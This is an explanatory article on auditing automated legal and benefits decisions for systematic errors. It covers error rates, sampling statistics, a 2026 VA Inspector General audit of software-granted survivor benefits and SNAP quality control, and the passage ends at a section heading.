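# Auditing automated legal and administrative decisions for systematic errors

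## What an audit of automated decisions looks for

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. Governments use such systems to grant and refuse benefits, stop payments, reclaim money, accuse people of fraud and, lately, help draft rulings. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses one to decide claims from veterans' surviving families, and Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts it calculated by averaging their annual income. Auditors take a set of such decisions, work out what each should have been, and look for mistakes that share a cause.

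The shared cause matters because software is consistent. An official who misreads a form harms one applicant, but a program with the wrong income limit applies it to everybody until someone changes the program, which can take years.

### Four kinds of system

Most systems apply fixed rules, match records, score people with a statistical model trained on past cases, or generate text. Many do more than one of these.

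When a system applies fixed rules, the usual error is a mismatch between the code and the law. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that programmers alter rules as they code them. According to Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, Colorado's benefits software applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public comment procedure for new regulations. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) based on income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It also refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, in breach of Colorado law. The system still has faults. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, describes a glitch that the contractor Deloitte took months to correct while an eligible client had no coverage.

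A program can also apply the right rule to a wrong record. *System Errors and Due Process*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, recounts the 2009 US Supreme Court case *Herring v. United States*, in which police arrested a man on a warrant that had been cancelled several months earlier. The cancellation had never reached the database. Matching one list against another also risks confusing one person with another. The US No Fly List caught thousands of travellers, including toddlers, partly because its software could not tell similar names apart. Rerunning such a system on the same records will give the same wrong answer, so an auditor has to check the records against evidence from outside the database.

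A learned model can make systematic errors even when nobody has written a bad rule. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives an example from private hiring. Amazon built a model to screen job applications, and testing showed that it systematically disadvantaged women, a bias it had learned from the industry's past. Government fraud models pose a further difficulty when an agency investigates only the people its model flags. The agency then never learns how many of the others were cheating, or whether investigating different people would have uncovered more fraud. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

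Generated text can be fluent but false. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and that they could not evict tenants who refuse to pay rent. The chatbot only gave advice, and a false statement of law in a draft ruling would do more damage. A language model may also answer the same question differently on different days, in which case one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

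In practice, the categories can be hard to separate. Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set hours of care for disabled people, and it cut an amputee's hours because his record listed "no foot problems". The entry was accurate in a narrow sense, but the rule absurdly treated it as a sign that he needed less care.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a benefit is open to people aged 60 or over. Of 10,000 otherwise eligible applicants, 200 are exactly 60. A programmer wrote "over 60" into the code, so the system refuses all 200. In another office, clerks apply the right rule to the same 10,000 claims by hand, but misread the date of birth on 200 files badly enough to change the result.

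Both offices have made 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Re-adjudication means deciding a case again from its evidence. If a second clerk who also misreads 2% of files re-adjudicates the clerks' 200 cases, about four will be wrong again. If the other office reruns its program on its 200 cases, all of them will be wrong again. The clerks' mistakes are random errors, which vary from case to case and have no common cause. The program's mistake is a systematic error, which has a common cause and recurs whenever a case has the feature that triggers it, in this example an age of exactly 60. Correcting one line of code would eliminate the program's errors, whereas more careful staff would only reduce the clerks' errors.

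A single case rarely shows whether an error is isolated or systematic. The majority in *Herring* held that the stale warrant was not a "systematic error", but The Volokh Conspiracy questions whether the Justices could be sure. That doubt seems fair. One outdated record looks like a slip, but if the office that cancels warrants routinely fails to tell the office that keeps the database, each unreported cancellation could lead to another wrongful arrest.

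### Why appeals leave the cause in place

The traditional protection against a bad decision is the right to challenge it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government cuts off welfare payments. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Court assumed agencies would decide more accurately if individuals had the kind of rights they have in court.

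Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, doubted that hearings alone could do this. In the 1970s he described a "management side of due process", meaning that an agency should measure the quality of its own decisions without waiting for complaints. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) sets out his reasoning and adds later evidence. Part of his reasoning was that appeals are "mysteriously selective". People pick the cases they expect to win, and many with good cases have neither the money nor a lawyer. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal, and in many programmes nobody else has the right to, so tribunals hardly ever see a mistaken grant.

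The other part is that a successful appeal corrects only the case appealed. Suppose ten of the 200 refused 60-year-olds appeal and all ten win. They get their money, but the other 190 do not, and the system applies the same line of code to next year's 60-year-olds. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability programmes, had found that even its human judges did not much change how they decided when their decisions were sent back, and that the decisions kept coming back for largely the same reasons.

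Cost also puts a lone appellant at a disadvantage. US courts weigh the individual's interest, the government's interest and the risk of error to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. Citron objected that weighing these case by case undercounts a repeated mistake. Suppose an examination of the code costs $100,000 and each claimant stands to lose $2,000. A judge has little reason to order the examination for one claimant, but 200 claimants together stand to lose $400,000.

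Litigation sometimes addresses the cause of systematic errors. A federal court barred Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm after officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners also conceded that they had missed errors that the disabled residents' side uncovered. But this required a lawsuit about the system itself, and its effect was limited to Arkansas. Calo and Citron wrote in 2020 that New York officials were still using the same defective algorithm.

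Mashaw's view became official advice early on. In *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, drew on his work. It urged agencies to set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, to measure their decisions against those standards continuously by statistical methods, and to use the results to improve. An agency's routine check of a share of its decisions is now usually called quality review. ACUS renewed the advice in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), which warns agencies not to judge quality by appeals alone, since appealed cases may not represent the rest. Appeals are still useful as a warning, because a sudden cluster of reversals on one issue shows reviewers where to look.

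Both recommendations concern human adjudicators and their staff, not software that decides by itself. Mashaw's argument applies more strongly to software, because a human judge might at least remember being overturned on appeal.

### What counts as wrong

An auditor has to determine which sampled decisions are wrong, and agencies define "wrong" differently. The Social Security Administration wants a decision to be "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant". The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' disputes over benefits, has counted a decision as accurate if it is "deficiency free". The 1973 recommendation was that agencies separately score the substance of the decision, the gathering of evidence, and the regularity of the procedure.

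There are good reasons to score a decision's outcome, reasoning and notice separately. The most obvious error is a wrong outcome, which can be wrongly adverse (a refusal, suspension, debt or fraud finding against someone who should not have received it) or wrongly favourable (a grant or payment to someone with no right to it). But an adjudicator can also reach the right outcome for a bad reason, for example by misapplying two factors of a five-factor test that don't affect the result in that case. The error harms no one until a case arises in which those factors matter. A correct refusal can also be unlawful if the letter gives no adequate notice of the reasons, because the applicant then cannot tell whether to contest it.

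Published figures often combine wrong outcomes with procedural errors. According to the 2025 article by Ho and colleagues, agencies handled nearly half of all refusals of US food assistance in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. Some of those households were ineligible and got a defective letter, so the combined figure doesn't show how many should have received food aid.

Wrong decisions also differ in their consequences. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) noted that a US disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average, while the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. If every avoided error saved $30,000, getting one more claim in a hundred right would save $300 per claim decided, enough to justify 60% more spending on administration. He pointed out that avoiding a mistaken grant does save the taxpayer $30,000, but avoiding a mistaken refusal transfers $30,000 to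 the claimant and saves nobody that amount. The reason to avoid mistaken refusals is that the money is worth more to a severely disabled person than to the treasury, a benefit not measured in dollars. An auditor can avoid having to value the two kinds of error by reporting adverse and favourable errors separately, which leaves readers to weigh them.

All of this requires a reference decision, which the auditor treats as correct when judging the system's decision. A birth certificate settles it for a rule such as "60 or over", but disability is far harder. Mashaw pointed out that ability to work is a continuum, while the decision is yes or no. A 55-year-old semi-skilled worker with high blood pressure and chronic back trouble is near the borderline, and competent examiners will disagree about whether he qualifies. Mashaw even said that either decision could count as accurate in the close cases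 that make up most of the judges' work.

Some disagreements between judges are hard to explain by close cases alone. Ho and colleagues, in their 2021 report, cite two disability judges in the same office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. If their caseloads were alike, the outcome of at least 70% of cases would have depended on which judge got the file. Either most claims in that office were close, or at least one judge was applying the wrong standard, which seems more likely. The practical remedy is to have two reviewers decide the same sampled cases without seeing each other's answers, and to publish how often they agree, because an audit whose reviewers disagree on 10% of cases cannot reliably measure an error rate of 3%.

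The reviewers also need a stated threshold for counting a decision as an error. They may ask whether they would have decided the case the same way, or only whether a court would overturn it. A court that defers to the agency on questions of fact will let some factual mistakes stand, so reviewers who use the court-based test will find fewer errors in the same files.

### Wrong out of how many

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the size of some set of decisions, and the choice of set can greatly change the result. In an invented example, an agency's software decides 10,000 claims, granting 9,000 and refusing 1,000. It wrongly refuses 200 claims and wrongly grants 90, so 9,110 applicants are eligible and 890 are ineligible. One hundred applicants appeal their refusals, and 60 of them rightly win.

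| Errors counted | Divided by | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | All decisions | 290 / 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Wrong refusals | All decisions | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Wrong refusals | Eligible applicants | 200 / 9,110 | 2.2% |
| Wrong refusals | Refusals | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Refusals overturned | Appeals | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Wrong grants | Grants | 90 / 9,000 | 1.0% |
| Wrong grants | Ineligible applicants | 90 / 890 | 10.1% |

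The agency can truthfully report an error rate of 2%, and its critics can truthfully report one of 60%. The 20% figure is the most useful one for someone who has received a refusal letter.

An error rate is nearly useless without its denominator. The Volokh Conspiracy repeats a lawsuit's allegation that a private US insurer overrode doctors with an AI model that had a 90% error rate, but does not specify 90% of what. If the figure refers to refusals that patients appealed, the rate among all refusals could be far lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be high, and we can't tell which from the 90% figure alone.

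An auditor can draw up the same table for each group of applicants. Cofone and Strandburg propose using the results as a warning sign. If errors fall mostly on one group, or mostly favor the agency, they argue that the agency should have to explain the pattern and disclose more about the system. They do not treat the pattern as proof of illegal discrimination.

### How many cases to check

A real auditor doesn't know any of these totals and has to estimate them from a sample. If the auditor chooses the cases at random, the results can be projected to the whole caseload with a known margin of error. For example, if 20 of 400 sampled decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

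Finding a rare error at all is a separate problem. If an error affects a share p of cases, one case drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n cases are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one example is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

An audit of 160 cases has about an 80% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of the caseload. It has only about a 15% chance of finding one that affects 0.1%, although in a programme with a million claims that error would affect a thousand people. To have a 95% chance of finding the rarer error, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases.

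If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate in the full caseload could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. (Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives 2.996/n.) A sample of 160 with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 1.9%, but a caseload of 100,000 could still contain nearly 1,900 wrong decisions.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer or tool finds, and an agency can measure it by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. At a detection rate of 50%, the chance of catching the 1% error with 160 cases drops from 80% to about 55%, and a sample in which the reviewer finds no errors rules out only error rates above about 3.8%.

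Random sampling of the whole caseload is also an inefficient way to find errors confined to one type of case. Suppose the 0.1% error arises only in one type of claim, which makes up 1% of the caseload, and affects a tenth of those claims. Thirty cases drawn at random from that type would include an example about 96% of the time, compared with 15% for 160 cases drawn from the whole caseload. A part of the caseload that an auditor samples separately is a stratum. Someone must already suspect the right stratum, however, and the 2021 ACUS recommendation cautions that stratified samples may systematically miss certain problems. The alternatives it lists are reviewing every case, which is impractical at high volume, and selecting cases with known features, which helps with familiar problems but may miss new ones.

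Mashaw saw a drawback even in reviewing every decision. An agency that corrects each mistake individually feels less pressure to ask why mistakes keep happening, whereas one that has reviewed only a sample has to think about the cases it did not see. With software, finding those cases can be quick. Once an auditor knows that the code requires applicants to be "over 60", a search for applicants aged exactly 60 will list everyone it wrongly refused, provided the agency has kept their dates of birth and the reasons for each decision. Calo and Citron note that benefits systems of the same generation as Colorado's often kept no such records, which made their decisions hard to challenge.

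## Automated survivor benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

When an American veteran dies of an illness or injury caused by military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents can claim a monthly tax-free payment called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation. The Veterans Benefits Administration, a branch of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), decides these claims, and since about 2020 it has let software grant some of them with no human involved. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, audited a year of those grants by checking a random sample of 160 for its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, published on April 30, 2026. All 160 had the same fault in their paperwork, and nine had an error that affected the money paid.

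### How the software grants a claim

A survivor applies on a standard form. The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them, and applies fixed rules. The VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service, which runs the programmes for survivors, wrote the rules, and the department's technology office turned them into code. If a claim satisfies every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces a letter to the survivor. If a claim fails any rule, the software passes it to staff, who gather the evidence and decide the claim themselves.

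The software can therefore grant a claim, but only an employee can refuse one. A bad rule can make the software grant benefits to the wrong person, set the wrong amount or start date, or leave a claimant waiting needlessly for a human decision.

*A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes one of the auditors' examples of a bad grant. A family applied after a veteran died of heart disease in 2023, and two days later the software approved payments totalling $22,692. It had linked hypertension (high blood pressure) with pulmonary hypertension, a different condition that affects the arteries of the lungs. Making that link requires a medical opinion. If a rule treats the two conditions as one, a search for grants with pulmonary hypertension on the death certificate would find others that may be wrong. The auditors do not report running such a search. They estimated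 the number of payment errors from their sample.

### Two groups of 80 cases

Between September 2023 and August 2024, the software made 8,488 grants of the kind under review. Early testing had suggested that it erred more often when hypertension caused or contributed to the death. The auditors therefore divided the grants into two strata, 1,003 involving hypertension and 7,485 involving other causes, and randomly sampled 80 from each. A single random sample of 160 would have contained only about 19 hypertension cases, too few to estimate their error rate reliably.

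Equal samples from unequal groups distort any overall figure, because hypertension cases made up half the sample but only 12% of the grants. The remedy is to give each sampled case a weight, which is the number of grants it stands for. The auditors used weights but did not publish them. They can be worked out from the totals, though what follows is an inference and not something the auditors reported. The plan allowed for up to ten extra cases to replace any that turned out to be outside the review's scope, and the auditors estimated that 8,119 of the 8,488 grants were within it. These numbers fit a draw of 81 hypertension cases and 84 others, with one and four of them out of scope:

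1,003 / 81 = 12.38 grants for each hypertension case

7,485 / 84 = 89.11 grants for each other case

With eighty cases at each weight, the weighted total is 8,119, which matches the published total. Under these weights, one error among the "other" cases adds about seven times as much to the projection as one error among the hypertension cases.

The weights also reveal how many cases of each kind had a given fault. The auditors found nine payment errors and projected them to 418 grants, and only one split of the nine gives that number:

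5 × 12.38 + 4 × 89.11 = 418

Four hypertension cases and five others would have given a projection of 495, while six hypertension cases and three others would have given 342. The same arithmetic works for the other faults. In this table, the sample counts and projections come from the auditors, and the two middle columns are inferred.

| Fault | Cases in sample | Hypertension (inferred) | Other causes (inferred) | Projected grants |
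|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fails the evidence requirement | 160 | 80 | 80 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 79 | 80 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits favourable findings | 145 | 75 | 70 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 71 | 63 | 6,493 |
| Payment error | 9 | 5 | 4 | 418 |

For the summary sheets, the unweighted share is 84% (134 of 160) and the weighted share is 80%. The two shares would differ much more for a fault concentrated in one stratum. Nine payment errors would project to about 111 grants if all nine were hypertension cases, and to about 802 if none were.

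### A fault in every decision

US law requires the VA to tell claimants what evidence it considered. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate, often omitting the evidence that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. The law also requires the VA to state its findings in the claimant's favour, for example that the veteran's service caused the death. Such findings bind later decision-makers unless clearly mistaken, which could protect a survivor whose claim the VA reopens. The automated letters had a section titled "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the reader to a generic attachment on the legal criteria.

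When every sampled case has a fault, the usual formula for a margin of error breaks down. It depends on how much the cases vary, and these did not vary at all, so it would give a margin of zero. The auditors used a version of the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval after the two statisticians who devised it. If a share p of all grants has the fault, the chance that 160 random cases all have it is p^160. The lower limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since a 90% interval allows a 5% risk of error at each end:

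p^160 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/160) = 0.9815

Multiplying by 8,119 gives 7,969, which matches the published limit and is rounded to "at least 8,000" in the text. This treats the 160 cases as one simple random sample, but only 80 of them came from the stratum holding seven-eighths of the grants. A stricter calculation that allowed for this would put the limit at about 7,860, which would still mean that nearly all the grants had the fault.

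The figure for favourable findings may understate the problem. The same formula gives the published lower limit of 7,020 if 145 of 145 letters failed, but not if 145 of 160 did. This suggests that the auditors had only 145 letters to judge and that all of them failed.

Although the faults were nearly universal, the auditors found that the evidence supported most of the grants. Most of these survivors were therefore rightly receiving money but had a deficient decision or letter in their files. Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) misreported the lower limit for claims with a paperwork fault as the number of claims ruined.

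An agency can lower the error rate in an audit by changing either its decisions or the standard they are measured against. The VA eliminated one of the faults by changing the standard, without changing the software. Its manual had required a long written explanation for each decision, and 159 of the 160 lacked one. The auditors presented their early results in March 2025, and later that month the VA deleted the requirement for both human and automated decisions. Staff said that human claims processors had often ignored it anyway. The auditors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the software cannot tell when a case needs a longer one.

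### Nine payment errors

The software made four kinds of payment error. It granted benefits for a death unrelated to service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out an extra allowance for surviving spouses who need a caregiver. The first two favour the claimant, the last harms the claimant, and a wrong start date can do either.

The projection of 418 grants is about 5% of the total, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713, or from 1.5% to 8.8%. The margin of 294 on each side corresponds to 1.645 standard errors, so one standard error is about 179 grants. The auditors then chose to report a more cautious number. A two-sided 90% interval leaves a 5% risk that the truth is below its lower end. A one-sided 90% limit accepts a 10% risk there and makes no statement about the upper end, which places it 1.28 standard errors below the estimate:

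418 − 1.28 × 179 = 189

That is 2.3% of 8,119, the basis for the headline finding that "at least 2 percent" of decisions had payment errors. The same method gave a best estimate of $6.7 million in improper payments, with an interval from $1.6 million to $11.8 million and a one-sided lower limit of $2.7 million.

Reporting a lower bound is defensible when the estimate depends entirely on nine cases, but readers can easily mistake the bound for the estimate. The VA Office of Inspector General makes this mistake on its own web page for the review, which gives the lower bound as "an estimated $2.7 million". The best estimates of the problem's size are 5% and $6.7 million.

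The interval is probably not exact, although a note labels it that way. It is symmetrical, like the ordinary approximation, whereas an exact interval for a rare error extends further above the estimate than below it. If the inferred split is right, four "other" cases account for 356 of the 418 projected grants, so one case more or fewer would have changed the total by 89. An exact 90% interval for four errors in 80 cases runs from about 1.7% to 11%.

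The 160 cases nearly settled whether decisions listed the evidence properly, but left the extent of payment errors very uncertain. If even 5% of decisions had listed the evidence properly, a simple random sample of 160 would almost certainly have included at least one (the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 3,700). A payment error that affects one grant in 20 appears in the sample only a few times, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. Halving the margin of error would have taken about four times as many cases. Splitting the 160 cases in proportion to the sizes of the two strata, 19 and 141, would have cut the margin from 294 to about 235, but would have provided little information about hypertension.

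The sample was even less likely to reveal faults the auditors had not yet seen. A rule error affecting one in 200 "other" grants had only a 33% chance of appearing among those 80 cases. The auditors later examined 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors, which is good evidence that the paperwork faults persisted. But a sample of 20 would miss an error affecting 5% of decisions more than a third of the time.

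The review also cannot show how many survivors the VA wrongly turned away. Nieberg reports that the auditors found no wrongful denials, but they had sampled only grants. Her article describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, although the auditors' total also includes underpayments. The auditors published no separate figures, so the review does not show how much taxpayers lost or how much survivors are still owed.

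### Why the agency's own checks missed the faults

An analyst had reported the evidence problem years earlier, in April 2020, noting in the VA's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report the same month without changing anything. It reasoned that the decision would mention the death certificate, the letter would mention the application, and the two together would satisfy the law. The auditors say the automation started in May 2020, but the agency says November 2019, which fits better with the analyst reporting the defect in April 2020. Whichever date is right, the agency could have corrected the fault before the software had issued most of its decisions.

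After that, the agency's quality reviews were unlikely to find the problem. The Pension and Fiduciary Service uses separate checklists for claims decided by people and by software. The checklist for human decisions covers the summary of evidence, the development of the claim and whether the overall decision was appropriate. The automation checklist covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. It did not cover whether the letter stated the favourable findings, or whether the explanation and the internal summary sheet met the manual's requirements.

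A reviewer who uses such a checklist will miss almost every error it doesn't cover, no matter how many cases they review. Comparing the software with its own rules also can't detect flaws in those rules, because software that follows them perfectly will pass even if they produce a deficient letter. The Service also reviewed the software after upgrades and when it noticed trends, but neither kind of review led to any recommendations for improving the automation during the year the auditors studied.

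In its written response to the VA Office of Inspector General, the agency defended having separate checklists for manual and automated claims. It argued that the manual checklist exists to catch "human variance", which software that follows fixed requirements does not have. That is a good reason to check fewer letters, since reviewers can learn nearly as much from one letter based on a template as from a thousand. But they still need to check every part of that letter, because somebody has to compare the template with the law at least once. The auditors replied that they had never asked for identical checklists, only for one that could find decisions and letters that break the rules.

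The agency agreed to revise the automation checklist, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation on July 8, 2026. The closure does not show that the new checklist works. The auditors have 160 decisions with known faults, and the agency could easily test the checklist by using some of them as seeded errors.

### Sampling and the law

The agency's other objections concerned the sample and the law. It expressed "significant concerns" about how the auditors had concluded that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had only suspected this, and had sampled the hypertension claims separately to test it. They also said that they had explained the method to the agency's head of quality sampling at the outset, that nobody had objected before the formal response, and that the Service's own quality staff agreed with the errors the auditors identified.

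The agency also complained, rightly, that the auditors never showed how the two groups compared. The inferred split is five payment errors in 80 hypertension cases (6.3%) and four in 80 other cases (5%). A difference of one case is no evidence that hypertension claims are riskier, and the auditors could have ended the argument by publishing the comparison.

The agency maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the statute sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. That would answer an objection that the right information was in the wrong document, but not the objection that the letters referred to a generic attachment instead of giving any findings about the claimant. Pension and Fiduciary staff had agreed in May 2025 that the letters lacked proper notice, and the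 agency promised to improve them when it moved to a new software platform, with a target date of October 31, 2026. No court has ruled on the point, so "legal error" in the review means an error under the Inspector General's reading of the statute.

A separate dispute concerned what Congress knew. The PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, required the VA to submit a plan for modernising its claims technology. The plan had to describe how the VA would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". Neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that software was already granting some survivors' claims from start to finish. The agency's lawyers had advised in 2022 that the principles were aspirational, because the Act uses "should" and not "must", and did not rule out automatic payment of certain survivor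 benefits. This may be a sound reading of the Act, but it doesn't explain why the plan omitted the practice. The Inspector General recommended that the agency consult its lawyers again, and also closed that recommendation in July. The recommendation to correct the decisions and letters was still open in August 2026.

### The earlier review of high blood pressure claims

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) had already warned the agency about its quality checks. It examined a different tool, used for living veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for hypertension. The software collected blood pressure readings and medications from VA records into a summary sheet. An employee, not the software, set the rating, using the sheet and the rest of the file.

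The auditors checked 30 of the 97 claims completed in the project's first six months and 30 of the 86 completed in the next four. They found eight wrong decisions in each batch, or 16 of 60 (27%). Some of the sheets also omitted readings, gave inaccurate ones or failed to show that a reading came from an emergency room visit, when blood pressure may be high for other reasons. But the auditors traced the wrong decisions mainly to the project office's guidance to its staff, which departed from the VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's predominant blood pressure and on when the evidence was sufficient without a medical examination.

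The agency's own reviewers examined 167 of the project's 183 claims. They reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the auditors found deficient. An outside contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. One of the project's leaders conceded that the original reviewers, who normally checked the work of regional office staff, may have been the wrong people to judge automation. As with the survivors' claims, the problem was that the review missed errors, not that it covered too few cases.

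Checks on the final decisions, by contrast, failed because they covered too few claims. The agency relied on its ordinary quality review, which had checked only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. With a true error rate of 27%, three randomly chosen claims would all be correct about 39% of the time, so this result was weak evidence that the decisions were accurate.

### Accuracy figures for disability claims

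The hypertension project grew into a much larger system called Automated Decision Support. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports that the system now compiles evidence for more than 170 diagnostic codes under a $485 million contract with IBM, and that in December 2025 the Inspector General approved the VA's response to the 2023 findings. The VA also uses AI to fill in the toxic exposure memos that some claims require, according to U.S. Medicine. It has indefinitely paused another tool that would have proposed a disability rating for an employee to approve.

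Officials emphasise that people remain in charge. One of them, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". A listener could easily miss that this statement does not cover survivors' claims, some of which are decided without an employee.

The VA publishes accuracy figures for disability claims every week. In spring 2026, its three-month accuracy rate was about 94% for individual medical issues, against a target of 98%, and about 84% for whole claims. The rate for whole claims is lower because many claims include several issues. If a claim has three issues and staff decide each correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, they will get all three right about 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). The whole-claim rate is more useful to veterans who want to know whether to trust their decision letter.

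These rates come from reviews by the agency's own specialists. The War Horse reports that the specialists check three to five random claims from each employee each month. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told the site that successful appeals would be a better measure. That measure would come from outside the claims operation, but appealed cases are not a random sample of claims.

Press reports suggest that the current tools still make mistakes. In July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees had reported that claims technology produced incorrect information, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, included employees' accounts of an automated tool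 whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Employees who use a tool every day are well placed to notice its mistakes, but measuring how often they occur requires a sample.

The VA says its accuracy is improving. In NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (August 2026), a VA spokesperson pointed to rising internal scores, and the department's public data showed about 83% of claims free of error, up from a low of about 79% in 2024. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for the Inspector General, told the outlet that the agency looks for errors with a limited checklist, whereas her auditors look for any departure from policy or law and "find a higher error rate". Both accounts may be accurate, because a score can rise for years while a fault that the checklist omits affects every claim, as it did with the survivors' letters. A fairer test of the tool would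 have outside reviewers re-adjudicate two random samples of similar claims, one prepared with its help and one without.

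## US food assistance: an error rate measured every month

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, already has outsiders check a random sample of its decisions. Every month, each state samples households that received benefits, reinvestigates their circumstances and works out what each should have received. Federal staff then repeat part of the work. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September.

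States decide who gets SNAP and how much, although the federal government has until now paid for all the benefits. Caseworkers enter a household's income, rent and other details into state eligibility software, which applies the rules. Reviewers compare the amount paid with the amount due, so they can catch mistakes made by the caseworker, the software or the household, such as forgetting to report a new job. The error rate combines all three sources of error, so a state has to review individual cases to find out whether its software is at fault.

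### From a sample to a state's rate

States together review about 50,000 households a year, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Reviewers interview each household and check its answers against evidence such as rent receipts and pay records.

The federal handbook then requires two comparisons, according to a 2015 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. First, the reviewer compares the benefit paid with the benefit due given the household's actual circumstances that month. If the difference is within a set dollar threshold, the review ends with no error. Otherwise, the reviewer recalculates the benefit, ignoring changes the household did not have to report, such as some pay rises between renewals. An error counts only if the second difference also exceeds the threshold, and the reviewer records the smaller of the two differences. The auditors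 argued that this understated errors and broke the department's own regulations. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP for the department, replied that the auditors' method would penalise states for some payments that were correct under the statute.

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments in dollars, divided by the benefits paid. The two do not cancel out. If a state pays two households $300 each, one $60 too much and the other $60 too little, it has spent the right total but has an error rate of 20%. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that a few large mistakes can outweigh hundreds of small ones because the rate counts dollars. In 2025 overpayments came to 9.28% of benefits and underpayments to 1.33%, or roughly $8.8 billion and $1.3 billion.

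Federal reviewers take a random subsample of the cases each state has completed, with a target of 400 in the largest states and 150 in the smallest, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal monitoring*. They decide these cases again, and a state that disagrees with a finding can ask for an arbitrator. The department then adjusts the state's figures with a formula from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance*:

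y′ = y + b(X − x)

Here X is the average error per household that the state found in its full sample, x is the average it found in the re-reviewed cases, and y is the average that federal reviewers found in the same cases. The slope b is how much the federal finding tends to rise for each extra dollar of error the state found. The department applies the formula separately to overpayments and underpayments.

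In an invented example, a state reviews 1,000 households with an average benefit of $300, and federal staff re-review 400 of them.

| Average per household | Overpayments | Underpayments |
|---|---|---|
| State's finding, all 1,000 cases (X) | $14.00 | $3.00 |
| State's finding, the 400 cases (x) | $13.00 | $3.50 |
| Federal finding, the 400 cases (y) | $17.00 | $4.00 |
| Slope (b) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted average (y′) | $17.90 | $3.60 |

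For overpayments, the calculation is 17 + 0.9 × (14 − 13) = 17.90. Federal reviewers found an average of $17, but the state had found a slightly lower average error in those 400 cases than in the full 1,000, so the formula raises the federal average by 90 cents. The state's own error rate was $17.00 / $300, or 5.7%, and its official rate is $21.50 / $300, or 7.2%. The method saves work because 400 careful federal reviews correct the results of 1,000 state reviews, but it depends on the federal reviewers being willing to disagree with the state's.

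### Errors that do not count

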